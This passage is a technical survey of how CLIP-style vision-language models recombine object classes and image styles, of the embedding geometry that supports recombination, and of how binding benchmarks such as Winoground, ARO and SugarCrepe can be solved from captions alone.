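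Letting updates accumulate is risky. TPT normally resets the model after every image. Without the resets, accuracy dropped below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because each wrong prediction became part of the training signal for the next. Builders who want a model to keep learning in use can reduce this risk by resetting it regularly, or by keeping its weights fixed and storing what it learns separately.

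## Testing familiar classes in unfamiliar styles

Suppose a model has seen photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats but not of dogs. Can it recognise a sketch of a dog? Testing a model trained on web data can't settle this, because nobody can be sure that the data contained no dog sketches. For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues therefore trained small CLIP models from scratch on data they had assembled themselves. They treat an object's class and a picture's style as separate concepts, so a new combination is a class and style that never appeared together in training.

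### The mixtures and the test

The drawings come from DomainNet, a dataset that Peng, Huang and colleagues built to study changes of style and described in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018). It has about 0.6 million images of 345 everyday classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraws". For the first five, Peng and colleagues typed phrases such as "aeroplane painting" into image search engines. Twenty annotators then removed wrong results, which left about 423,500 of 1.2 million images. The quickdraws are doodles by players of the game "Quick, Draw!", with 500 per class.

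Kempf and colleagues held out 15 classes, including axe, banana, lion, penguin, saxophone and traffic light. They chose these at random, taking at most one from each broader category and rejecting any that seemed too similar to one already chosen. They trained every model on photographs of all 15, mostly from the part of ImageNet for which Fang and colleagues had recovered captions. DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers generated them from templates such as "a sketch of a penguin". About half the captions used a general word like "image" instead of the name of the style.

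The test for every model was to label sketches of the 15 held-out classes, choosing from all 345 class names, so guessing would give about 0.3% accuracy. Accuracy was averaged over classes, and each model was trained three times. For a given test style, the training sets were kept about equal in size, though the photographs-only set was slightly smaller.

| Training mixture | Sketches in training | Other drawn styles | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
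|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | none | none | 19.5% |
| sketch style left out | none | all four | 30.1% |
| photographs and some sketches | the 330 other classes | none | 19.2% |
| many styles and some sketches | the 330 other classes | all four | 28.1% |
| many styles, different sketches | only classes that the test never offers as answers | all four | 36.9% |
| upper bound | all 345 classes | all four | 44.3% |

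The first four rows are the main mixtures. The fifth is a control, and the last gives the model's performance when it has seen sketches of the tested classes.

Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and quickdraws to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the added images included no sketches. When these styles were added one at a time, some raised accuracy a lot and others slightly lowered it.

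Recombination made up for only part of the missing data. Even the best mixture without sketches of the tested classes was 7 points short of the upper bound. Gradually adding those sketches to the other mixtures raised accuracy roughly in proportion to the number added, and accuracy reached the upper bound only once all of them were included.

The upper bound depends on the mixture. It was higher, at 50.3%, with photographs and sketches but no other drawn styles, probably because the total size was fixed and adding the other styles left room for fewer sketches. Comparing the 28.1% with 50.3% would count the effect of having fewer sketches as a failure to recombine.

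### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

Accuracy was slightly lower when the training data included sketches of 330 classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of those classes.

In an invented example, a model gives a sketch of a dog scores of 3 for "dog", 2.5 for "wolf" and 2 for "cat". We then train it on sketches of cats, but not of dogs or wolves. Training on each sketch moves sketch-like images towards "cat" and away from the other captions in the batch. If this adds 1.5 to the "cat" score of anything that looks like a sketch, "cat" gets the highest score, 3.5, even though the model still ranks "dog" above "wolf". If the training sketches had shown only chairs, the increase would have gone to "chair" and would do no harm in a test that offers only the three animals.

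The researchers tested this by replacing the 330 classes of sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, after removing every class that overlaps with DomainNet. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% in the mixture with many styles, and from 19.2% to 27.1% in the mixture without them. Part of the gain might be because the replacement sketches come from a different collection and show different objects. But the researchers also varied how many of the queried classes appeared among the training sketches, and accuracy rose fairly steadily as that number fell, with two exceptions. This trend supports the shortcut explanation.

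The model may still favour the classes it has seen sketched, but the 36.9% does not reflect this because the test excludes those classes from the possible answers. A user whose list of labels includes both kinds of class should expect something closer to 28.1%.

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, found the same pattern in models fine-tuned on roughly half the classes of a new dataset or style. In one example, accuracy on the missing classes fell from about 23% to about 3%. The models could still tell the missing classes apart, but they scored the fine-tuned classes too high. When the researchers ignored the scores and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, accuracy on the missing classes was higher than before fine-tuning. Adding one constant to the scores of all the missing classes also recovered much of the lost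 accuracy. In the invented example, adding 1.5 to "dog" and "wolf" would give 4.5, 4 and 3.5, and "dog" would again have the highest score.

The evidence that partial exposure hurts is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. The drop from 30.1% to 28.1% is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and there was no drop for clip art or paintings. With other image encoders and larger sets of photographs, the effect on clip art and sketches ranged from a drop of 1.5 points to a gain of about 4. Kempf and colleagues report similar trends with SigLIP's loss function.

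### What classifiers without captions can do

To see what language contributes, Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, using class labels instead of captions. The table compares these classifiers with CLIP on the held-out classes for two training mixtures. One leaves out the test style entirely, and the other includes that style for the 330 classes that were not held out. Both contain all the other styles.

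| Test style | CLIP, style left out | Classifier, style left out | CLIP, some classes seen | Classifier, some classes seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clip art | 27.4% | 30.8% | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| paintings | 33.8% | 35.7% | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| sketches | 30.1% | 27.4% | 28.1% | 22.2% |
| quickdraws | 4.8% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

When the style was entirely new, the classifier beat CLIP on every style except sketches, including infographics (14.5% to 13.6%), although Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP is consistently somewhat more robust. Training on varied styles also helped the classifier as much as it helped CLIP, raising its accuracy on sketches from 15.0% with photographs only to 27.4%. A model can therefore benefit from varied training images without captions or a shared space.

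CLIP was ahead of the classifier when the training data included some classes in the test style. This partial exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by between 5 and 9 points in every row of the table, and CLIP's by at most about 3. Replacing the sketches with sketches of classes outside the test raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 30.1%, so the shortcut affects the classifier too.

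Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's advantage, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions because the classifiers also had a different loss and optimiser, and made 90 passes through the data instead of 32. Alternatively, CLIP may benefit from captions containing the word "sketch", which allow it to link the style to that word, whereas a classifier can link the style only to classes. Training CLIP on sketches with only general captions would test this.

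### The failure on quickdraws

Quickdraws were by far the hardest style. With the 330 other classes included, CLIP correctly labelled 50.7% of quickdraws of classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of quickdraws of the held-out classes, which it had seen in every other style. The crudeness of quickdraws can't fully explain this gap, because the model reached 51.5% on the held-out classes once it was trained on quickdraws of them.

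The researchers next tested whether the captions were causing the low accuracy. Half the quickdraws had captions with words like "doodle", and their image vectors formed a group separate from the other styles. The model may have been matching the drawings to the word "doodle" at the expense of the class name. The researchers retrained it with only general captions. Quickdraw vectors then overlapped much more with those of other styles, but accuracy on held-out classes fell further, to 0.7%.

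Kempf and colleagues then looked inside the image encoder. A network can map quickdraws and photographs of cats to the same region of the shared space by two largely separate routes. The quickdraw route then works for the classes it was trained on but fails on a quickdraw of a penguin, because the network learned to recognise penguins through the routes for photographs and paintings. They checked for this by comparing the styles in three ways.

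**Arrangement of the classes.** At a given layer, they averaged the vectors of each class within a style and made a table of how similar each class is to every other. They then compared the tables for two styles using centred kernel alignment:

CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*))

*K* and *L* are the two tables, and HSIC measures how strongly they vary together, so the result works much like a correlation. It is high if, say, lions are close to tigers and far from pizzas in both styles.

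**Shared neurons.** For each class in each style, the researchers estimated how much setting each neuron's output to zero would change the score for the correct class. They kept the most influential 10% of neurons in each layer. To measure the overlap between two styles, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 100 neurons with 50 in common contain 150 different neurons, so their overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

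To measure shared connections, they linked each of these neurons to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. The result is a circuit, a map of the parts of the network that matter most for one prediction. To compare two circuits, they labelled each neuron with its own identity and those of its neighbours, repeated this to take in more distant neighbours, and counted the matching labels. Identical circuits score 1.

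Quickdraws scored lowest on all three measures, although the model tested was the one whose final vectors overlapped well. On shared connections, quickdraws scored 0.218, compared with an average of 0.268 for the other styles. The quickdraw score was the same for classes the model had seen as quickdraws, so a lack of training examples doesn't explain the low score.

This shows that output vectors can be well aligned even when the processing behind them differs. It is weaker evidence that these differences cause the failure, because nobody tested whether making the model share more of its processing improves accuracy. The pattern also depends mostly on one style. Infographics had the second-lowest score for shared connections, 0.246, yet CLIP reached 68% of its upper bound on them in the main experiments, compared with 63% on sketches.

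The shortcut probably also contributes to the failure. When trained without any quickdraws, CLIP scored 4.8% on the held-out classes and the classifier scored 10.1%. Adding quickdraws of other classes to the training data lowered these scores to 1.7% and 0.7%. Quickdraws are easy to tell from other pictures, so the rule "all quickdraws show seen classes" is easy to learn.

### Designing a test of this kind

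A tester should hold out whole pairings of class and style but include every class and every style somewhere in training. Otherwise, as *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) points out, the test measures how the model handles an unseen concept instead of an unseen pairing. The held-out classes should be varied, and the experiment is worth repeating with a different set. With 15 classes, each one accounts for 6.7 points of the average, and training the same model three times doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of classes.

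Varying the number of pairings used in training also helps. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of object combinations for testing and trains on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest, which shows where a model starts to fail. The number of pairings should vary separately from the number of images. In the image generators studied in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, covering more combinations helped more than adding images of the same ones. For colour and shape, models trained on 75% of the combinations got every held-out combination right.

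Four control models make the main result interpretable: one trained only on photographs, one trained without the test style, one trained on drawings of classes outside the test, and one trained on the tested pairings of class and style. The last should be trained on the same mixture of other styles as the model under test. Data meant to contain only photographs should also be checked for other styles. Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned web images that Kempf and colleagues used as a larger base dataset, contains many sketches and clip-art images, and a model trained on it without DomainNet's drawings scored 48.3% on the held-out sketches.

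Test results depend on the list of possible answers as well as the images. Pearson and colleagues distinguish tests that offer only unseen combinations as answers from tests that also offer seen ones. Running both on the same images separates two faults. If a model does badly with all 345 names but well with only the 15 held-out names, it can recognise the classes but is biased towards the ones it saw in that style. If it does badly with both, it hasn't learned to recognise the held-out classes in that style. Guessing gives 6.7% with 15 names, so the short list will raise any model's score. A model's score on the short list is therefore best compared with that of the model that never saw the style, tested on the same list.

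Measuring how much the processing overlaps across styles is worthwhile mainly when the output vectors look well aligned but accuracy is still poor, and it doesn't replace testing the held-out pairings. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on more varied styles shared more features across styles in their final vectors, but the quickdraw results show that this kind of overlap isn't enough for good accuracy.

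### Limits of scale

Kempf and colleagues used about 0.5 to 10 million training images, compared with the 400 million pairs behind OpenAI's CLIP. Their experiments took about 25,000 hours of computing, mainly on modest graphics cards, and they knew of no larger collection sorted by style. They expect the findings to hold at larger scales because training on varied styles helped with all three sets of photographs they tried. The effect of seeing only some classes in the test style was less consistent. With Conceptual 12M, models with this partial exposure did slightly better than models for which the researchers had left the style out. Larger datasets may weaken the shortcut, or the sketches and clip art already in Conceptual 12M may have spoiled the comparison.

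The earlier experiment on a larger dataset provides some indirect evidence. It removed close matches to the test sketches from 200 million web images, and CLIP lost only about 5 points. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model may have made up for the missing images by recombining what it had learned from other sketches and other pictures of the same objects, though they say further analysis would have to rule out other explanations. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that the released CLIP, despite its web-scale training, is also weak on quickdraws, and attributes this to how much they differ from its training data.

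## The geometry that recombination requires

Tests on held-out combinations show whether a model recombines concepts, and examining the arrangement of its vectors can help show how. The simplest arrangement that would allow recombination is additive structure, in which the vector for a picture of a red car is roughly a "red" vector plus a "car" vector. Vectors for 20 colours and 50 objects would then cover all 1,000 combinations, including those missing from the training data. This works only for pictures of a single object, because a plain sum can't record which colour belongs to which of two objects.

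### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, looked for additive structure in CLIP's text vectors. They approximated the vector of each phrase as

*u*(red, car) ≈ *u*₀ + *u*(red) + *u*(car)

Here *u*₀ is the average vector of all the phrases, and *u*(red) is the average vector of the red phrases minus *u*₀. Trager and colleagues call the parts "ideal words" and prove that these averages give the closest additive approximation. An ideal word differs from the vector of the actual word because it averages over many objects. The ideal word for "green" therefore mostly captures the colour, whereas in "green house" the noun affects how CLIP's text encoder represents "green".

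The same recipe works for image vectors. Suppose the average vectors for four kinds of picture are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | car | house |
|---|---|---|
| red | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 2, −3) |
| blue | (1, 4, 2) | (1, 4, −2) |

We treat the blue house as unseen and predict its vector from the other three. Going from the red car to the blue car adds (−3, 3, 0). Adding the same step to the red house gives (1, 5, −3). The true vector is (1, 4, −2), so the prediction is off by √2, or about 1.41, which is 31% of the true vector's length. The prediction is still the closest match to the true vector, which is 3.74 away from the red house and 4 away from the blue car.

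If we compute the parts from all four vectors instead, each vector is 0.35 away from its additive approximation, and the *R*² is 0.986. The error on the unseen combination was four times as large, as it always is in a two-by-two table. An *R*² that includes every combination therefore describes the arrangement well but makes unseen combinations look easier to predict than they are.

CLIP's vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, but adding parts together generally gives a vector that is off the sphere. Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) describe how to fix this in *Compositionality with Primitives* by flattening the sphere around the average vector, adding the parts there, and mapping the result back to the sphere. They also find that this step is often unnecessary. For example, a program can recognise a sliced banana by comparing the image with the "sliced" part and the "banana"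 part separately and adding the two scores.

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words on MIT-States, which contains photographs of objects in various states, and UT Zappos, which contains pictures of shoes. CLIP had to name both the attribute and the object.

| Text vectors | Number for MIT-States | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|---|
| one for each pair | 28,175 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| one for each actual word | 360 | 10.0% | 8.4% |
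| one for each ideal word | 360 | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Additive structure can help with robustness to background changes as well as with recombination, because ideal words can average out a misleading background. For Waterbirds, where the background often doesn't match the bird, Trager and colleagues averaged the text vector for each type of bird over descriptions of land and water. This raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.3% to 64.6%, and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.0%.

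### Three conditions on a model that recombines

Additive structure makes recombination possible. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) sets out conditions under which recombination requires it.

The setup has *k* concepts, such as colour and shape, with *n* values each. A combination *c* has one value *c*ᵢ for each concept *i*, and the encoder turns its picture into a vector *z*(*c*). A linear readout gives each value *j* of concept *i* a score, *h*ᵢⱼ(*z*) = *w*ᵢⱼ · *z* + *b*ᵢⱼ, and picks the highest-scoring value for each concept. In zero-shot classification with CLIP, the text vectors serve as the weights *w*. Let *T* be the combinations in a training set, *h*ᵀ the readout trained on them, and *p*ᵀ its scores converted to probabilities. The conditions refer to a list of permitted training sets.

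| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| divisibility | the space has room for every combination | for every *c*, some *z* satisfies argmaxⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ(*z*) = *c*ᵢ for all *i* |
| transferability | training on any permitted set gives correct answers for all combinations | argmaxⱼ *h*ᵀᵢⱼ(*z*(*c*)) = *c*ᵢ for all *T*, *c* and *i* |
| stability | training on a different permitted set leaves the probabilities unchanged | *p*ᵀᵢⱼ(*z*) = *p*ᵀ′ᵢⱼ(*z*) for all *T*, *T*′, *i* and *j*, and the vector *z* of any image |

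Transferability implies divisibility, but it also requires more than additive structure. Suppose a red car is at (0, 0), a blue car at (2, 0), a red house at (2, 3) and a blue house at (4, 3). These vectors are additive, since "blue" always adds (2, 0) and "house" always adds (2, 3). A colour readout trained on everything except the blue house labels the blue house correctly. But if the blue car is missing instead, the boundary that best separates the colours is the vertical line x = 3, halfway between the two houses. The blue car is at x = 2, so the readout labels it red. This happens because the "house" step points partly in the "blue" direction. If "house" added (0, 3), at right angles to "blue", the boundary would be x = 1 whichever combination was missing.

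Uselis and colleagues prove that for concepts with two values, the three conditions force the vectors to be additive, with the step for each concept at right angles to the steps for the others:

*z*(*c*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ)  and  (*u*ᵢ(1) − *u*ᵢ(0)) · (*u*ⱼ(1) − *u*ⱼ(0)) = 0 for *i* ≠ *j*

The proof covers two lists of permitted training sets. One has every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other has every set made up of a central combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in one concept. For colour and shape, both rules give sets of three. The argument then runs as follows:

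1. When a linear readout can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. We can scale the scores so that these nearest examples get exactly +1 or −1.
2. The set centred on the red car contains the red car, the blue car and the red house. The blue car is the only blue example, so it must be the nearest one on its side, and its colour score is +1.
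3. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some permitted set, and stability keeps the readout the same across sets. All blue things therefore score +1 for colour and all red things −1, whatever their shape. By the same reasoning, all cars score −1 for shape and all houses +1.
4. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. In the set centred on the red car, this line joins the blue car to some point *P* between the red car and the red house. In the set centred on the blue car, it joins the red car to some point *Q* between the blue car and the blue house. Since the readout is the same, the two lines are parallel and equally long, so *P* + *Q* = red car + blue car. The shape scores of the two cars add up to −2, so those of *P* and *Q* must too. No point on either segment scores below −1, so *P* is the red car and *Q* is the blue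 car.
5. The step from red car to blue car is therefore a fixed multiple of the colour readout's weights. The same holds for houses, so the vectors are additive.
6. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shape step is at right angles to the colour readout's weights, and therefore to the colour step.

The converse also holds in this setting: additive vectors with steps at right angles satisfy all three conditions.

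The result depends mainly on stability. Without it, Uselis and colleagues can construct spaces in which a linear readout gets every combination right although *R*² is as low as 0.32. The proof also assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the readout is retrained, whereas a real encoder learns once from a single dataset. The readout has to be linear, because a flexible enough one could memorise the answers. For concepts with more than two values, the researchers test the natural extension of the result but don't prove it. The "requires" in their title therefore applies to recombination that works equally well from any permitted training set, and a model could name every unseen combination correctly without this geometry.

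Divisibility also limits how many concepts fit in a space. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. In general, *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions, however many values each concept has. If every matching value must get one fixed score and every wrong value another, *k* concepts with *n* values each need at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions. A CLIP model with 512 dimensions would then have room for only five concepts with 100 values each.

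### Measuring the structure in trained models

To inspect a trained encoder, a builder can follow the procedure that Uselis and colleagues used:

1. Collect pictures that vary a few concepts systematically, and average the vectors that share a value to get the parts. If many combinations are missing, solve for the parts by least squares, because plain averages would be skewed.
2. Train a linear readout for each concept, and keep only the directions that the readouts use. The vectors also record things that the labels don't cover.
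3. Rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Otherwise one strong concept can dominate the result. In an artificial example where the vectors held no information about the second of two concepts, *R*² was 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.
4. Compute *R*² = 1 − Σ‖*z* − Σᵢ *u*ᵢ‖² / Σ‖*z* − *z̄*‖², where *z̄* is the average vector.
5. In the original space, measure the cosine similarity between parts that belong to different concepts, ignoring its sign. It should be close to 0.
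6. Repeat the measurements on an untrained network, which gives a baseline.

On three collections of systematically varied pictures, versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO had an *R*² of about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. The average similarity between parts of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 without training. The trained models therefore have this structure, but only partially. An *R*² near 0.5 could mean either that all the concepts are roughly additive, or that some are almost perfectly additive and others hardly at all.

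Encoders with a higher *R*² also recognised unseen combinations more accurately. This held on all three collections and for training sets covering 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although the trend flattened where accuracy was close to its ceiling. The two measurements are not fully independent, because the readouts that determine accuracy also set the directions used to compute *R*², so a poor readout could lower both. The trend also appeared when CLIP's own text vectors replaced the trained readouts, so poor readouts are less likely to explain the whole trend.

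### Whether the structure depends on text

DINO models learn from images alone, yet they follow the same trend as CLIP and SigLIP. Vaish and colleagues also find separable attribute and object parts in DINOv2. One of their two methods uses text vectors to weight the images before averaging, but the other simply averages the image vectors that share a label. An image encoder can therefore develop additive structure without sharing a space with text.

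This weakens the claim that recombination depends on a shared space. As with robustness, a shared space may still make the structure easier to use, because text vectors can replace trained readouts.

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) propose in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* that text does strengthen the structure, because language is made of discrete words and contrastive training passes its structure on to the images. To test recombination, they built ImageNet-AO by pairing 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which gave combinations such as "fluffy warplane" and "straw bathtub", and having an image generator draw each pair. People removed pictures that didn't show both the attribute and the object. The researchers then searched several public training sets and dropped any pair whose two words occurred together in a caption, and any picture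 with a close match. About 21,000 combinations remained. These checks can't guarantee that the pairs are new to OpenAI's CLIP or to SigLIP, because their training data is private.

CLIP models whose vectors kept attributes and objects more separate tended to be more accurate on ImageNet-AO. The separation was stronger in text vectors than in image vectors, and models with more separation in their text vectors also had more in their image vectors. Abbasi and colleagues examined this separation more closely using rendered pictures of coloured shapes. They identified the 100 vector components most informative about each factor, such as object colour or wall colour, and counted how many of these components different factors shared. They also took two pictures that differed only in the object's colour, and counted how many components they had to swap before CLIP matched the picture to the other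 colour's caption.

| Training data and image encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO | Overlapping components | Components swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, ViT-L/14 (large) | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION, ViT-B/32 (base) | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 (large) | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/32 (base) | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| YFCC, ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

For each of the first two data sources, the larger model is better on all three measures. This pattern does not hold across sources. OpenAI's large model needs only 5 swaps, while LAION's base model needs 90 and is still almost 9 points more accurate on new combinations. Model size and training data may therefore account for much of the correlation. SigLIP also shows that generally better models do not always recombine better, since its stronger versions did better on ImageNet but somewhat worse on ImageNet-AO.

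Abbasi and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that contrastive training transfers separation from text to images. The argument assumes that the image vector already has one part for the object and another for the attribute, so it explains at most how those parts become independent. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Comparing the additive structure of those two models would be a more direct test and would isolate much of the effect of captions.

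### More data or more combinations

If text isn't necessary, the training images may produce the structure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch on pairs of concepts, such as the colour and identity of a digit. They separately controlled the number of training images and the number of combinations those images covered. They chose the best version of each network by its test-set score, to measure recombination at its best.

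With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than on familiar ones. This result was nearly inevitable because each value appeared in only one combination. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a model can't learn from any number of such images whether a label refers to the colour or the digit. The experiment shows that more data can't make up for a complete confound, but it is weaker evidence about a web collection in which most adjectives occur with many nouns.

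The experiments that varied the number of combinations are more informative:

| Share of combinations in training | What the vectors held | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | concepts only partly recoverable | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | concepts fully recoverable, structure only partly additive | 60% to 80% |
| over 75% | *R*² above 0.8, steps nearly at right angles | above 90% on most datasets |

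In the middle range, a readout trained on every combination could recover both concepts perfectly, but the network's own readout still made many errors on unseen combinations. The network had encoded both concepts, but not in a form that let its own readout generalise reliably. Even very large web datasets lack many combinations. Uselis and colleagues checked possible pairings of common nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M and found that most never occurred.

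The 2025 paper proves that in an additive space, two combinations per value determine all the rest, provided that the parts are sufficiently independent. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. When the researchers recovered parts from two combinations per value in pretrained models, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset, but other concepts were much harder. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. Builders should therefore measure additive structure for the concepts their application depends on, because a good result for colour may not carry over to shape.

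### From correlation to cause

Changing how varied the training combinations are changes both the geometry and the accuracy, which is good evidence that varied combinations cause both. It doesn't show that the geometry causes the accuracy, because varied data might improve the features in some other way and produce additive structure as a by-product. The theorem doesn't settle this for real models either. It shows that exact additive structure is enough for recombination in an idealised setting, but trained encoders have only about half of that structure by the *R*² measure.

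A stronger test would change only the geometry. Trager and colleagues came close when they replaced CLIP's text vectors for whole pairs with sums of ideal words. This left the images and encoders unchanged and removed only the part of each text vector that didn't fit the additive pattern. Removing that part raised accuracy by 3.8 points on MIT-States but lowered it by 1.6 points on UT Zappos. The experiment changed only text vectors, however, and CLIP may have seen many of the pairs in training. To test image vectors, a researcher could train two encoders on the same incomplete set of combinations and penalise departures from additive structure in only one of them. If the structure itself matters, the penalised encoder should do better on the missing combinations.

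## Testing whether attributes are matched to the right objects

A binding test measures whether a model can tell a red cube beside a yellow sphere from a yellow cube beside a red sphere. Such tests are hard to build because the model must have no other way to get the right answer, such as picking the more plausible caption. Researchers have built several benchmarks since 2022, but most turned out to have a serious flaw.

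### Winoground and the group score

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses 400 items that four experts put together by hand. Each item has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that ignores word order cannot tell these captions apart.

The model scores all four pairings of image and caption. Let *s*₁₂ be the score of image 1 with caption 2, so that *s*₁₁ and *s*₂₂ belong to the correct pairs. An item can then pass in three ways:

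- **Image-to-text:** each image scores higher with its own caption, so *s*₁₁ > *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₂ > *s*₂₁.
- **Text-to-image:** each caption scores higher with its own image, so *s*₁₁ > *s*₂₁ and *s*₂₂ > *s*₁₂.
- **Group:** all four inequalities hold.

The group score is the share of items for which both correct pairings outscore both wrong ones. A model that assigned scores at random would pass each direction a quarter of the time, since each amounts to two coin flips. It would pass the group test one time in six, or 16.7%, because there are six equally likely ways to choose the top two scores out of four, and only one consists of the correct pairings. Both directions use the same four scores, so they are not independent, and multiplying the two quarters to get one in sixteen would be wrong.

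| | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP (base size) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the group score. But Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) labelled all 400 items for *Why is Winoground Hard?* and found that many are hard for reasons unrelated to binding. Some depend on a tiny or blurred detail, and one requires the model to read the French words for "hot" and "cold" in the picture. Others hardly involve recombination, because the reordered words mean something unrelated, as in "banana split". Only 171 items were free of such complications, and a score of 50% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way.

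### Captions that give the answer away

ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order) solved the problem of size with more than 50,000 test cases, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made by automatically altering existing captions. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* describes the benchmark. A typical item pairs one photograph with two captions, such as "the plate is on the table" and "the table is on the plate". The score is the share of photographs for which the model ranks the correct caption first. Chance is 50% with two captions and 20% in the word-order parts, which offer five.

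Nobody needs to see the photograph to answer this item, because plates are usually on tables. In 2023, Wu, Li and colleagues, in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, gave only the captions to language models. For a caption of *n* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, they computed

PP = −(1/(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁),  with *i* running from 2 to *n*

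which is low when each word is likely given the words before it, and chose the caption with the lowest value. The smallest GPT-2, an early language model about the size of a vision-language model's text encoder, easily beat CLIP.

| Part of ARO | Chance | CLIP | GPT-2, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| attributes | 50% | 61.4% | 76.6% |
| relations | 50% | 59.8% | 85.1% |
| word order (COCO) | 20% | 47.7% | 95.3% |
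| word order (Flickr30k) | 20% | 59.1% | 96.3% |

To remove this advantage, Wu and colleagues averaged three larger language models and kept only the items that the average got wrong, about 15% of the total. They call a model's accuracy on these items its hard test accuracy. The linguistic gap is the model's overall accuracy minus its hard test accuracy, and it should be near zero for a model that doesn't rely on plausibility.

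They applied the measure to NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had fine-tuned with altered captions as hard negatives. These are the results for attributes:

| Model | All items | Hard items | Linguistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4% | 57.9% | 3.4 |
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 63.2% | 60.4% | 2.7 |
| NegCLIP (replicated) | 74.9% | 61.7% | 13.2 |

Wu and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the altered captions taught NegCLIP only which sentences are plausible. If NegCLIP had gained only a preference for plausible captions, its accuracy would have fallen on the hard items, where the plausible caption is wrong, but it rose slightly. Either NegCLIP also got better at matching images to text, or it learned textual cues that the three language models don't capture.

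Hard test accuracy is a harsh measure, because a model that always gave the same answers as the language models would score zero. A fairer measure weights the hard items and the remaining items equally, so that model would score exactly 50%. On this measure, NegCLIP scores about 69.5% and the ordinary fine-tuned model about 62%. The difference of about 7.5 points is nearly two thirds of NegCLIP's apparent gain of 11.7 points.

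### SugarCrepe and the limits of filtering

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same fault more widely. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, a model that rates plausibility or one that checks grammar outscored the best CLIP models without seeing any images. They built a replacement in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites a caption from COCO so that it no longer fits the picture, with instructions to keep it sensible and grammatical.
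2. People remove rewrites that still describe the picture correctly.
3. The plausibility and grammar models score both captions, and a program drops items until neither score favours the correct caption.

Each of the 7,512 items has one image and two captions, so chance is again 50%. In one item, the captions are "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" and "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". The two text-only models scored about 50% this time.

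*A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) showed that other text-only models could still find the answer. The strongest one tested was an image-captioning model fine-tuned on COCO and run without images.

| Change to the caption | CLIP | Captioner, no image |
|---|---|---|
| object added | 77.2% | 97.8% |
| attribute added | 68.2% | 99.3% |
| object replaced | 90.9% | 71.6% |
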